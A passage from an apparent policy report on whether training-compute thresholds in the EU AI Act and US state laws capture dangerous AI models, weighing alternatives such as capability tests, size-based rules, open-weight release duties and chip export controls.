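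There is better evidence for this kind of failure than for dangerous university models. Magic matched a leading open-weight base model at text prediction using about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a sixtieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Text prediction isn't the same as dangerous capability, but the general fall in the compute needed to train capable models probably extends to at least some harmful skills.

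Growing budgets have the opposite effect. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the threshold and letting developers challenge the result, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

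The same threshold can therefore cover too many ordinary models and miss models that needed less compute to reach the capabilities it was meant to catch. Raising it solves the first problem but makes the second worse. The right direction to move it depends on whether the law is supposed to track the leading models or a fixed level of danger. The AI Act mostly tracks the leading models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. A model that could cause as much harm as the leading models of 2023 might then drop out of the category even though it is just as dangerous as before.

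### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. One example was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, which Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year with, by the usual rule, about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker also noted that better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can improve a model greatly without adding much to its training compute.

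The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) makes the related legal argument that a threshold based on a single number departs from the AI Act's original aim, which was to regulate uses of AI without favouring any particular technology.

Later work on inference compute, the compute used to run a model, adds to Hooker's case. McFadyen and colleagues' cybersecurity results suggest that how dangerous a model is can depend on how much inference compute its user applies. Thresholds based on training compute don't account for this amount, which is still unknown when training ends.

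Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that regulators should use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use capability tests and other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Compute suits this initial filtering because regulators can check it from outside and developers would have trouble hiding a very large run.

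On this view, flagging Falcon 180B is a tolerable mistake. The developer of a wrongly flagged model has to do some testing, and a regulator can clear the model afterwards. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the filter then doesn't send it for closer inspection. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but this is only a partial remedy because someone still has to find the model first.

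Heim and Koessler have the better argument about the largest training runs, because a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP deserves scrutiny even if it turns out to be harmless. But the Kimi and Claude examples support Hooker's argument that regulators shouldn't treat a model below the threshold as safe, particularly as developers get more capability from each operation.

### How much time does oversight of the largest developers buy?

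Pilz, Heim and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest investors addresses the worst risks for a time, because those companies should reach dangerous capabilities first. Governments could require these companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. That would leave time to prepare before smaller developers catch up, for example by using the strongest models to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Preparing for biological threats may be harder, because in some areas attackers could have an advantage that better models don't remove.

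The length of that period depends on how a capability spreads. If everyone else had to train their own model and the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year, it would take a little over five years before 100 A100s could reproduce, in a year of training, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP. If companies release comparable open-weight models, the period is the four to ten months by which those models trail the best closed ones. Release decisions therefore currently affect the period far more than falling compute requirements do, and a government that planned for five years could have less than one.

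Fogelson and colleagues show why a single policy may not suit every danger. Some dangers require only a model that is good enough, for example to explain a known procedure correctly. Small budgets are eventually enough to build such a model, and a rule for a few large companies then no longer contains the risk. Governments would need many more developers to comply, or would have to enforce the rules through the chips themselves, which would take new technology and a lot of political will.

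Other harms depend on the attacker having a stronger model than the defender, and for those the largest developers may still be the ones that matter. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that a lower rate of bad behaviour can be misleading if each failure does more damage as models improve. A compute threshold aimed at the largest companies could therefore keep working for some harms long after it has failed for others.

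### What could replace or supplement a threshold?

Capability tests would address the problem most directly, because they would detect a dangerous model however little it cost to train. But requiring them for every release would burden small groups. A serious test of biological or hacking skills requires specialists and unpublished questions, so a group that spent $1,700 on training could easily spend more on testing. It would be more realistic to give every model a cheap screening test and require full tests only for those that score high on it.

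The tests are not ready to be the sole basis for a law. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so regulators struggle to compare their results. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice instead. Tests can also miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning or with a larger token budget.

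Rules based on company size avoid arguments about individual models. They would cover Anthropic even if most of its models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. But revenue is a poor measure for universities, since a large American university can take in well over $500 million a year while its AI group has eight GPUs. California avoids this problem by requiring both high revenue and a very large model. New York's original bill exempted accredited universities doing academic research. Spending on AI development would be a better trigger than revenue, and it would also cover a start-up such as Mirendil, which has over a billion dollars in funding but might have few sales. Neither trigger would cover a small, skilled group with harmful intentions.

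Duties on the release of open weights would apply when a developer gives up control of a model. They would burden universities more than most companies, because academic groups normally publish their weights so that others can check and extend their work. If every small release needed an outside safety review, the groups behind models like Open-Qwen2VL might publish less. The duties make more sense for developers of models near the frontier, or for anyone who adds a dangerous capability to an existing model. They would not cover closed models, stolen weights or releases from countries without the same rules.

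The smallest change would be to update the thresholds regularly. The AI Act already requires the Commission to revise its thresholds when necessary, and California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027. The difficulty is making the updates in time. The Commission included a review of the EU's compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 but had put off further work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July text.

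Raising or lowering compute thresholds would affect few universities. Lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover Kimi K2.5 and the larger Apertus model, but no group with a single machine. Only a threshold near 10²² FLOP would cover university groups that train small models from scratch, and it would also cover hundreds of harmless models. Changing the thresholds can't do much about distillation unless the rules for counting compute change as well.

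### Chip export controls

American limits on selling advanced chips to China also treat compute as a way to control capability, but they restrict the hardware before anyone trains a model. They are better at limiting very large runs, and the experiments and services around them, than at stopping small projects. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 used A800s, which Nvidia sold in China, and the Tsinghua group used gaming cards. Export controls would therefore miss a dangerous low-budget model, and a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective as developers get more capability from each operation.

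Among universities, chip controls mainly burden Chinese ones, which have to use weaker chips or pay more for scarce ones. The controls also don't stop anyone from downloading a finished model.
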